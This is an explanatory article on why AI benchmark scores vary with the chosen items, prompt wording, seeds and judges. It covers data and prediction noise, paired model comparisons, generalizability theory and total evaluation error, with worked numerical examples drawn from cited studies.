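# When a benchmark score reflects the test draw and not the model: how it happens and how to detect it

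## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It has a set of questions or tasks, a way of putting them to a model and a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of right answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards (public tables of scores) rank models by them. A score depends on the model, but also on which questions the test's makers happened to pick, how someone worded the prompt and how the random choices fell while the model was writing. If any of these changes, the same model may well get a different score, and two models can even swap ranks. Most readers nonetheless treat the score as a property of the model alone.

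### From item to score

Someone first has to collect the *items*, which are the individual questions or tasks. The items used in a run form its *item set*. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test of hard multiple-choice science questions, has 198 items, and its makers could have ended up with a different 198. An item set can also shrink in use. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems, according to a newsletter post on how benchmarking works from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently.

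Next, someone writes the prompt that goes around each item, including the instructions, the answer format and sometimes a few worked examples. For GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI found a different wording in each of the four public code libraries it looked at. One ends by asking the model to think step by step, while another only asks for a letter at the end.

The model then generates its answers piece by piece, and at each point it has a probability for every possible next piece. When a setting called temperature is zero, the model takes the most likely piece. Above zero, it picks at random, with likelier pieces favoured. (The default temperatures in those four libraries run from 0 to 1.) The *decoding seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, so changing it can change the model's answer to the same prompt. The *training seed* fixes the random choices during training, such as the initial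 weights and the order of the data, so changing it produces a different trained model. This matters when comparing two training methods, but not when comparing two finished models.

Grading comes next. For multiple choice, a short program usually searches the answer for a letter. For code, a set of tests runs what the model wrote. For open questions, a second language model or a person marks the answer. Human graders disagree, and a grading model may add randomness of its own. The last step is to average the marks, which adds no randomness.

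A *draw* is one realisation of everything sampled to produce a score: the items, the prompt wording, any examples in the prompt and the random seeds. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve of the 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much, so the experiment cannot show whether the wording had any effect.

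Some choices change a score substantially but are not part of the test draw. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent) makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026) reports a larger effect on MatSciBench, an engineering benchmark, where OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% when it lost access to tools. Changes like these create a different test rather than another sample of the same one, so evaluators need to report these choices and hold them constant. Prompt wording is harder to classify. The same paper found that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions for different types of task. A reasonable rule is to count the wording as part of the draw whenever the evaluator would have accepted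 another wording just as readily.

### The score equation

It helps to write a score as a sum:

**score = overall mean + model effect + additive draw term + model-by-draw interaction + leftover noise**

This invented example illustrates the terms with numbers. Four models are scored on three draws of the same benchmark, and each entry is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
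|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| B | 64 | 70 | 58 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 46 |
| D | 71 | 76 | 65 |

The *overall mean* is the average of all twelve scores, 61.25. The *model effect* is a model's average minus that mean. B averages 64 over the three draws, so its effect is +2.75, and A averages 60, so its effect is −1.25. People hope to learn the model effect from a leaderboard.

The *additive draw term* is the amount by which a draw raises or lowers every model's score equally. Draw 2 is easy, and the four models average 66.75 on it, which is 5.5 above the overall mean. Draw 3 is hard, and their average is 5.5 below the mean. On draw 1, their average equals the mean.

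The *model-by-draw interaction* arises because a draw suits some models better than others. From draw 2 to draw 3, A and B each lose 12 points, while C loses only 9. Perhaps draw 3 has more questions of a kind that C is good at. *Leftover noise* is the variation that the other four terms do not explain. It includes much of the randomness in decoding, since a seed that happens to raise one model's score is not expected to raise another's.

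For A on draw 2, the first three terms add up to 61.25 − 1.25 + 5.5 = 65.5. The score in the table is 66, so the remaining half point is interaction and noise combined. Separating the two requires more than one score per cell, which means repeating the runs with the same items and prompts but new decoding seeds.

B leads A by 4 points on each of draws 1, 2 and 3. But A scores 66 on draw 2, while B scores 64 on draw 1. If A's developer had published the first score and B's developer the second, A would have appeared to lead by 2 points, even though both developers had reported their scores honestly. This can happen because each model scores 6 points higher on draw 2 than on draw 1, which is more than the 4-point gap between the models.

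Comparing the two models on the same draw removes the additive draw term, which is in both scores and cancels in the subtraction. The interaction does not cancel, so A's lead over C still varies across the three draws, from 10 to 11 to 8. That variation is unimportant here, but with a large enough interaction, the order of two models would depend on the draw, and a comparison on one shared draw would not settle which was better.

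The same split applies to a single answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, sets the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) equal to the model's ability, minus the item's difficulty, plus a term specific to that model and item. The last term is large when a model has memorised a question, or when a question happens to be easy for a whole family of models. The chapter also simulates repeated evaluations of a long benchmark and finds that shifts in prompts and items largely cancel in comparisons between models. This is only partly reassuring, because the simulation treats a prompt change as a change in item difficulty, which the equation assumes is the same for all models.

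A high score does not necessarily mean high ability, either. On a test with four options per question, a program that guesses will get about 25%. Such a program is a *null model*, a system that lacks the ability under test because it guesses, gives a constant answer or does nothing. Its score is a baseline for no skill. A *shuffled control* provides a similar baseline. The evaluator keeps the model's answers but randomly breaks the link of interest, for instance by reassigning the correct answers among the items, then scores the model again. Any remaining score cannot have come from that link.

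### These items, or others like them

Two evaluators can use the same score to answer different questions. Suppose a firm wants a model to fill in the same forty standard forms every month, and tests it on those forms. The firm wants to know how the model does on *these items*. Because they make up the whole job, the choice of items cannot be a source of error. The only uncertainty is that the model's answers may vary from one run to the next.

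People almost always use a public benchmark score to estimate how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. The answers to the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond are already known, so people care about the score as a guide to other hard science questions. For that purpose the 198 are a sample, and a model may have been lucky in which questions were included. The score is still the share of those 198 questions the model answered correctly, but that share can differ from its accuracy on hard science questions in general.

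Westfall, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the same choice with two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. The first title reports that a brain region reacts more to three particular nouns, including "chair", than to three particular verbs, including "run". The second reports the same difference for nouns and verbs in general. Nearly every researcher would pick the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. Westfall and colleagues judged that 63 of 100 randomly chosen imaging experiments used several stimuli in a setting that clearly called for generalising beyond them. They knew of no primary study in the field that had treated both participants and stimuli as samples.

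In their simulations, allowing for the choice of stimuli mattered more when there were fewer stimuli than participants. With 64 participants, 16 stimuli and moderate differences between stimuli, it reduced the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by 67% on average. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, the reduction was 17%. Adding participants lowered the uncertainty calculated by the usual analysis but provided no information about stimuli outside the experiment. Repeated runs of a model on a fixed item set have the same limit. A hundred runs on 198 questions will give a very precise estimate of the model's score on those questions, but won't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were drawn.

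### Earlier statements of the problem

Psychologists who study language had encountered this problem decades earlier. Westfall and colleagues quote one of them, Edmund Coleman, who complained in the 1960s that many studies "have little scientific point" if their conclusions hold only for the words in the experiment. Herbert Clark named the mistake in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise the argument in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. In a typical experiment, many participants respond to the same words. The standard analysis treated the participants as a sample of people who differ, but made no such allowance for the words. Words also have quirks, which affect all the responses to a given word, so those responses are not independent evidence. A difference between a list of nouns and a list of verbs may come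 from a few odd words on one list.

Clark proposed test statistics that treat participants and words as samples at the same time. Many researchers thought the more practical of them too strict, and the field settled on running one test across participants and another across items, and accepting a result if both were significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), checked the error rates by simulation. In extreme cases, either test alone gave false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. But Clark's statistics were indeed very conservative when the items differed little. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much the items vary to know how much protection is needed.

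Educational testing had reached a more general version ten years before Clark. Testers had long asked about a test's reliability, roughly whether it gives consistent results. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) reinterpreted this as a question about how well one can generalise from one observation to a "universe" of observations that might have taken its place. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, identify that article as the first on what became generalizability theory. Most researchers date the theory from a 1972 monograph, but Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, point out that its authors did most of the work in the 1960s. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) extended the 1963 article to measurements in which two aspects vary at once, such as the questions and the graders. They defined a person's *universe score* as the mean over all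 the potential observations, and called it "the ideal basis for interpretations or decisions", although one can't obtain it in practice. For a benchmark, the universe score is a model's average over every draw that the evaluator would have accepted. In the score equation, it is the overall mean plus the model effect, for a table that contained all those draws.

Computer scientists came to the problem through search. At TREC, a long-running contest for retrieval systems, teams run their systems on the same queries and documents, and the organisers score the lists of documents the systems return. In *A Statistical Analysis of the TREC-3 Data*, Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein modelled each score from the third contest's 42 runs on 50 queries as the sum of an overall mean, a run effect, a query effect and random variation. This is the score equation with single queries in place of draws and the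 last two terms merged. Queries accounted for 55% of the total variation in the main score, runs for 18% and random variation for 26%. In the contest's other task, routing, queries accounted for 71% and runs for 9%. After a correction for comparing all 861 pairs of the 42 runs, the difference between the best run, at 0.423, and the twentieth, at 0.269, was not statistically significant.

Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein concluded from the large query effect that different approaches work well on different queries. The query effect alone cannot show this, because a hard query that lowers every run's score by the same amount adds to the effect without changing the ranking. The evidence has to come from the remaining 26%, which mixes the interaction between runs and queries with noise because each run had only one score per query. Their conclusion is still probably right. The remainder is larger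 than the runs' share, and a search system normally returns the same list when someone repeats a query, which leaves little room for noise.

They also described the fifty queries as "really a random sample" of all the queries one could put to the database. This was an assumption, because nobody has a list of all possible queries to sample from. Nearly every AI benchmark needs the same assumption for its score to apply beyond its own items. Queries also vary in wording, not just in subject. A later retrieval study, *Topic Difficulty*, gave each search topic several wordings and found that the wording had about as large an effect as the topic, which earlier analyses had ranked as the largest factor.

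## The statistics of draw effects

Evaluators of language models can give the same item to the same model many times, so they can separate interaction from noise, which Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein could not do. The spread among repeated answers to one item shows how much of the variation is chance. The rest comes from differences between items.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Suppose a model answers item i correctly with probability p_i. Over all the items the benchmark could have included, these probabilities have mean m and variance s². The evaluator wants to know the accuracy m, and s² measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model.

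A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so if the model answers item i correctly with probability p_i, the variance of a single answer to that item is p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero for an item that the model always or never gets right, and largest, at 0.25, when p_i is one half. If p_i has mean m and variance s² across the items, the average of p_i² is m² + s², so the average variance within an item is m − m² − s². Adding the variance between items, s², gives m − m², the total variance of one answer to one randomly chosen item.

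Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the part within items *prediction noise*. It is the variation in the score when the same model answers the same items again. The part between items is *data noise*, which exists because the makers could have sampled another, equally good set of items. When a model answers each of n items k times, prediction noise averages out over all nk answers, but data noise averages out only over the n items:

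**variance of the score = (m − m² − s²)/(nk) + s²/n**

*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) proves this formula for right-or-wrong marks, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same split for marks of any kind. For a benchmark of 100 items with a mean accuracy of 0.6 and a spread in difficulty of s² = 0.10, prediction noise is 0.6 − 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.14 per answer.

| Answers per item (k) | Prediction noise | Data noise | Standard error of the score |
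|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00140 | 0.00100 | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 0.00070 | 0.00100 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 0.00014 | 0.00100 | 3.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.00100 | 3.2 points |

The standard error is the square root of the total variance, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Going from one answer per item to ten costs ten times as much and narrows the interval by less than a third. Even more answers per item would narrow it very little, because data noise alone keeps the standard error from falling below 3.2 points. Using the same thousand answers on a thousand different items would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

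How much repetition helps depends on s². If all the items were equally hard, s² would be zero, and ten answers to each of 100 items would be as good as one answer to each of 1,000. If the model always solved 60 items and never solved the other 40, repetition would change nothing. Real cases fall in between. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, Zhang and colleagues report a standard error of 1.65 points on 756 reasoning problems with one answer per problem at temperature zero, and 1.00 with fifty sampled answers per problem. For the larger 70B version on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with about 12,000 items, fifty answers per item lowered the standard error only from 0.44 to 0.40.

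Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise without repeated sampling. His example is a true/false test on which p_i is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so data noise is 1/12 per item and prediction noise is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each p_i becomes 0 or 1 and data noise rises to 1/4. The total for a single answer is still 1/4, but repetition can no longer reduce any of it. In another of Miller's examples, the change of temperature also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

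Evaluators have to estimate s² from the answers they collect. To estimate the total variance, they can average each item's k answers, take the variance of those n averages and divide by n. Splitting the total is harder because, with few answers per item, the averages differ partly by chance. At k = 2 in the example above, the item averages would have a variance of about 0.17, although s² is 0.10. Wang subtracts the expected excess. Without that correction, estimates from five answers per item on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had errors of about 70% even after resampling to 2,000 items.

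Running the whole benchmark several times and measuring the spread of the final scores estimates prediction noise, but very inefficiently. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one that first computes the variance within each item. The within-item estimator requires the random choices on different items to be independent. Decoding seeds normally meet this condition, but training seeds don't, since a single training seed affects a model's answers to every item.

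Which noise to report depends on the question. The firm that fills in the same forty forms every month needs only prediction noise. So does anyone who cares only about the 100 items in the example, for whom the standard error at k = 10 is 1.2 points. For someone generalising to similar items, it is 3.4 points. A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 answers as answers to 1,000 separate items. This gives 1.5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study of code generation in which this pooled interval was about double the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

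### Comparing two models on the same items

Most readers of a benchmark want to know the difference between two models. If A and B answer separate samples of items, the variances of their scores add up. With B as variable as A, the standard error of the difference in the running example is 6.9 points at k = 1. A *paired comparison* puts the same items to both models and subtracts their marks item by item. To see what this removes, write each model's chance of success on item i as a sum:

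**p_Ai = m_A + d_i + g_Ai**

**p_Bi = m_B + d_i + g_Bi**

Suppose model A scores m_A + d_i + g_Ai on item i and model B scores m_B + d_i + g_Bi. Here m_A and m_B are the models' average scores, d_i is how much easier or harder the item is for both models, and g_Ai and g_Bi are the amounts particular to each. Subtracting B's score from A's gives m_A − m_B + g_Ai − g_Bi. The shared difficulty d_i cancels, however large it is, but g_Ai and g_Bi remain because they need not be equal. The same algebra applies if i stands for a prompt wording or a whole draw. The draw's shared effect cancels, but the model-by-draw interaction remains, and the only way to shrink it is to average over more draws.

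Prediction noise does not cancel either, because the two models make their random choices independently. Pairing therefore helps only to the extent that the same items are hard for both models. In Miller's formula, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by 2/n times the covariance of the two models' item probabilities. If these probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 in the running example, the standard errors are those in the table, which also gives Wang's figures for typical pairs of models at about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks.

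| Analysis | Running example: standard error of the difference | HumanEval: standard error of the difference | HumanEval: smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6.9 points | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4.8 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 5.5 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2.2 points | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

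"Many" means ten in the running example, and "detectable" means significant at the 5% level. Averaging removes most of the prediction noise but leaves the data noise, and pairing does the reverse, so doing both gains much more than either step alone.

Wang computed paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found a simple regularity. With one answer per item, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

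**SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)**, where p is A's accuracy

When two models answer the same items and their results correlate at about 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about the same as the standard error of one score. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large. A reader can use this rule to check a published table without the underlying answers. On a benchmark of 500 items with both models near 70%, the paired standard error is about 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

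Wang explains the rule by assuming that the p_i follow a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), in which most items are either very easy or very hard. If two models have the same p_i on every item, their difference contains no data noise, and its prediction noise is exactly p(1 − p) per item. Real pairs of models are less similar than this, but the prediction is close for many benchmarks. The rule fails when models score near chance on tests where guessing works, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. It also failed for some coding systems that passed another model's answers through a fixed filter, because their attempts were not independent.

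In most of Wang's paired comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was usually less than half the prediction part. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the prediction part. Repeated answers therefore help more in comparing similar models than the 3.2-point floor on a single score suggests. The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while total noise was about the same.

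A difference in average accuracy may still disappear in practice. Wang imagines one model that is right 60% of the time on every item and another that is right 90% of the time. If users can take a majority vote over many answers, both reach 100%.

*Repeated-measures analysis of variance* extends the paired test to more than two models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that with two models, the test statistic from this analysis equals the square of the paired test's statistic. For everyday reporting, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends confidence intervals on differences between models, because these exclude the noise that the models share.

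### Adding a constant to each item

The cancellation extends from a pair of models to a whole leaderboard. Let S_fi be the mark of model f on item i, and suppose someone adds a constant c_i to every model's mark on that item. If all the models answered the same n items, the average mark of model f rises by

**(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)/n**

This expression does not depend on f, so every average moves by the same amount. The ranking and the gaps between averages don't change, however uneven the constants are.

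If models answered different items, adding a constant to every model's score on an item can change their ranking, because each model's average shifts by the mean of the constants on its own items. Suppose model A averages 60% on items 1 and 2, and model B averages 55% on items 2 and 3. Adding 20 points to every model's score on item 3 raises B's average to 65% and leaves A's at 60%, so B overtakes A even though neither model's answers changed.

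Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves both cases for forecasting. One proposed measure subtracts the model's error on each question from the market price's error. Because the price's error is the same for every model, the measure ranked the models exactly as their plain error scores did in 25 rounds of a forecasting benchmark.

The usual remedy for unequal item sets is to fit model and item effects together, treating each mark as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, an item effect and noise. The extra 20 points then go entirely into the estimated effect of item 3, and the model effects do not change. This works only if the item sets overlap, either directly or through other models. An *anchor*, a model or set of items that evaluators keep unchanged across draws, provides this overlap. Without overlap, evaluators cannot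 tell from the marks whether B was better or had easier items.

The proof covers only the case where a draw adds the same constant to every model's score, but a harder item set seldom lowers every score by the same number of percentage points. Suppose every item becomes harder by 3 units of log-odds, the scale on which the Stanford chapter subtracts difficulty from ability. A model at 73% falls to 12%, and a model at 50% falls to 5%. The models keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 23 points to 7. In a table of percentages, this would look like a model-by-draw interaction, even though difficulty increased equally for both models.

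### Errors that more items cannot remove

Besides the items and the answers, many benchmark scores depend on the prompt wording and on a judge, a second language model that marks the answers. Generalizability theory handles several such sources of variation, called *facets*, at once. In a *crossed* design, every model answers every item under every prompt, and every judge marks every answer. The evaluator can then estimate a separate variance, called a *variance component*, for each facet and each interaction.

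Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the theory to benchmarks that rely on judges. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeated judgments of each answer, and with V standing for a variance component, the error in comparing models is

**relative error = V(model × item)/n_i + V(model × judge)/n_j + V(model × item × judge)/(n_i n_j) + V(residual)/(n_i n_j n_r)**

*Relative error* includes only terms that can change how models compare. *Absolute error* also includes V(item)/n_i, V(judge)/n_j and V(item × judge)/(n_i n_j), which shift all the models' scores together. A judge who is equally strict with every model contributes to absolute error but not to relative error. An evaluator needs relative error to rank models under the same judges, and absolute error to compare a score with a pass mark or with another team's score from other judges.

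Adding items does not shrink the term V(model × judge)/n_j, because it contains no n_i. If a judge gives higher marks to one model's style, it will probably do so on every item, and the average will contain the whole bias. Anand measures reliability as V(model) divided by the sum of V(model) and the relative error. With one judge, reliability cannot exceed V(model)/(V(model) + V(model × judge)), however many items are used.

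Anand estimated that ceiling from 350,000 judgments. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat tasks, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges, below the conventional target of 0.80. A single judge could not reach the target with any number of items, and thirty items would require 25 judges. The panel included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. Without these three, the ceiling rose to 0.798, and five judges were enough. The six remaining judges had ceilings of 0.92 on Arena-Hard and 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2, two other public item sets. The ceiling always exists, but whether it matters depends on which judges the evaluator would accept.

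The form of the question matters even more. When Anand's judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That figure comes from only 11 systems, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, but even the lower end is above all the ceilings for single scores. In the pairwise format, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to run each pair in both orders.

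Estimates like these can also be wrong for mundane reasons. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated judgments were copies of earlier ones because the service cached its responses. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

The algebra is the same for prompts. An evaluator who uses a single wording keeps the whole model-by-prompt component, however many items the benchmark has. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data in which three language models mark 120 short texts by language learners under four wordings of the same instructions. Here the texts are being measured and the models are the judges. Repeated runs with one model and one wording agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is full agreement). But when other models and wordings counted as possible draws, the reliability of a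 single marking was only 0.74 for ranking the texts and 0.67 for their absolute marks. Marking each text five times raised the ranking figure to 0.78. Four markings, from two models under two wordings each, raised it to 0.88.

The evaluator also has to decide which facets are samples. If Kishore's three models are the only judges anyone will ever use, their disagreements with other possible judges are irrelevant, and reliability under the full set of wordings and models rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The data are the same, but the higher figure supports only a claim about those three judges.

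### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) builds these equations into a procedure called *total evaluation error*. The evaluator runs a small crossed pilot, estimates the variance components and calculates which extra calls would reduce the error most. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as samples, and models and temperatures as deliberate choices.

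One test used Chatbot Arena, a public site where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judge models evaluated 4,676 of its matches under five prompt wordings. Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and wording as the true value, then checked how often an ordinary 95% confidence interval from a single combination contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000.

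More data made the intervals worse because they shrank around the wrong value. Suppose the true share is 40%, and one combination of judge and wording reads 2 points too high. With 100 matches the standard error is 4.9 points, and the interval still contains the truth about 93% of the time. With 2,000 matches the standard error is 1.1 points, the 2-point bias is as large as ever, and coverage drops to about 55%. (These are invented numbers, for a single biased combination.)

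Messing's own intervals, which include the variance between judges and wordings, had coverage of at least 95%. At large sample sizes they were too wide for this test, because they also allow for judges and wordings outside the fifteen combinations. The test treats an average of judges as the truth, and those judges could all share a bias. A separate comparison with the human votes is more reassuring. Averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with those votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave scores, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner.

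MMLU is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, and the pattern there was different. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance in the estimated mean, and the prompt terms together made up only 2.7%. Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls and found that repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design that the procedure recommended. That design first added items, as a conventional evaluation would. Once it had used all 200 items in the pool, it spread further calls over the four prompt wordings. With more calls, its error was about half that of the conventional evaluation, which had no items left to add.

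These percentages depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Messing excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it broke off before giving an answer. Including that wording and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. On safety ratings from the benchmark AILuminate, wording contributed less than 0.5%, while differences between judges contributed 43.8%. No single figure for the effect of prompts applies to all benchmarks, so each one needs its own pilot.

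Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. These wider intervals suit claims about the models under any of the scaffolds, but they are too wide for claims about one scaffold, such as Terminus 2, which produced the scores that Messing compared.

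Noise can also become a bias if a developer tries several variants and publishes only the best. With K variants, the expected gain is the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is about 2 for K = 27. Messing chose that number because Meta reportedly tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. On the 4,676 matches, using a single judge and wording would have allowed a gain of 56 points on the Elo rating scale. Averaging over all the judges and wordings cut this to 32.

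### What the formulas assume

Total evaluation error treats prompt wordings as *exchangeable*, meaning that any one could replace any other. Messing therefore requires all the wordings to keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a much wider set, counting a plain prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as samples of common practice. Messing would treat step-by-step reasoning as a separate design choice. Both approaches are defensible, but the wider set will usually show more prompt variance, so readers need to know which prompts the evaluator considered acceptable to interpret a reliability figure.

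The formulas also assume that the effects are independent, which is often false for items. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this dependence raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for n items and k answers has the same weakness.

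Repeated answers can also break the assumption. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent right-or-wrong answers would, especially for agents, so the formula may understate prediction noise. The factor of 1.96 may also be unreliable for small benchmarks, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a fairly large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that intervals based on the theorem are inadequate below a few hundred items, and the worked example has only 100.

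The most disputed assumption is that the items are a random sample from some population. Benchmark makers often use whatever is available. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a review of language-model benchmarks found that about 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling and 12% relied on it entirely. Around 38% reused data from human tests or other existing sources. Questions from an exam without calculators, for example, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. If the items weren't drawn at random, it's unclear what the s²/n term describes.

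One reply is to stop treating the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population. Ye recommends this when the aim is to learn about the published problems themselves, such as which of two models does better on them. This is logically sound, but it doesn't help the many readers who want to know how a model would do on other questions. Wang thinks the fixed set is enough only where those exact items are the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a famous open problem. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, allow for both views by separately estimating "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" over similar ones.

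Miller responds by making the assumption openly. The formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* refer to a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. The most natural candidate is the set of items that the same makers would have produced by the same method on another occasion. This reading is reasonable and gives data noise a clear meaning. But the method may produce items unlike the work a user has in mind. Every item would then share the problem, so collecting more the same way would not reduce it, just as more items do not correct a biased judge. Messing calls this *coverage error*, a term from survey research, and says that total evaluation error cannot detect it.

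Even within one benchmark, the population that the test is taken to sample is partly the analyst's choice. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resamples MMLU in two ways, by drawing individual items and by drawing whole subjects from its 57. The second method estimates how the scores would vary if the test had covered a different mix of subjects, and using it does not imply that the 57 are a random sample of human knowledge.

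A standard error based on random sampling is too small for a user whose tasks differ from the benchmark's. It can be too large if the benchmark's makers deliberately balanced topics and difficulty, since a balanced set varies less than a random one. Someone has to collect new questions and run the models on them to find out how far the makers' questions differ from a user's, because this can't be worked out from scores on the existing items.

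## Running the same model again

Collecting new questions is slow, but anyone can rerun the old ones. A rerun keeps the items and wording fixed and changes something else, which researchers often call "the seed", although that term covers several different changes.

| What changes between runs | Same weights? | What the spread of scores measures |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding seed | Yes | Prediction noise |
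| Hardware, batch size or serving software | Yes | Small numerical differences that can alter an answer |
| Precision of the stored weights | No | The difference between two versions of a model |
| Training seed | No | How much the models from one training recipe differ |
| Seed that selects the items | Yes | Data noise |

A decoding seed has no effect at temperature zero, because the model doesn't choose its output at random. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how evaluation settings affect leaderboards, ran its models at temperature zero and set the decoding seed to 1234 only for readers who might later raise the temperature. Six other steps in its pipeline use random numbers, including resampling, breaking ties and choosing random subsets of items, and each of the six affects a reported number.

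### Decoding seeds

Small competition mathematics tests are a good place to look for prediction noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained a small open-weight model without an answer key, using its own majority answers as a guide. They then ran fixed versions of the model with three decoding seeds on 83 problems from the AMC competition and 30 from the harder AIME.

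| Model | Test | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | AMC | 66.0 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 0.8 |
| After training | AMC | 76.5 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 0.2 |
| Before training | AIME | 32.5 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 0.8 |
| After training | AIME | 44.6 | 46.5 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Trained on a wider pool | AIME | 41.7 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 0.7 |

These numbers are small for such short tests because each score averages 32 answers per problem, or 960 answers across the 30 AIME problems. Averaging 32 answers divides prediction noise by √32, or about 5.7. With one answer per problem, the standard deviations on the same 30 problems would be roughly 4 to 7 points.

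*Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-language models, measured the same kind of noise across a much wider set of tests. The Jais Team ran each model three times per benchmark, keeping the prompts, settings and judges the same and changing only the seed. The judges always chose the most likely next token, so they added no sampling noise. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The main exception was AA-LCR-Ar, a set of 100 questions about very long documents. Its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. On ArabicMMLU, which has over 14,000 questions, the standard deviation averaged 0.2 or less.

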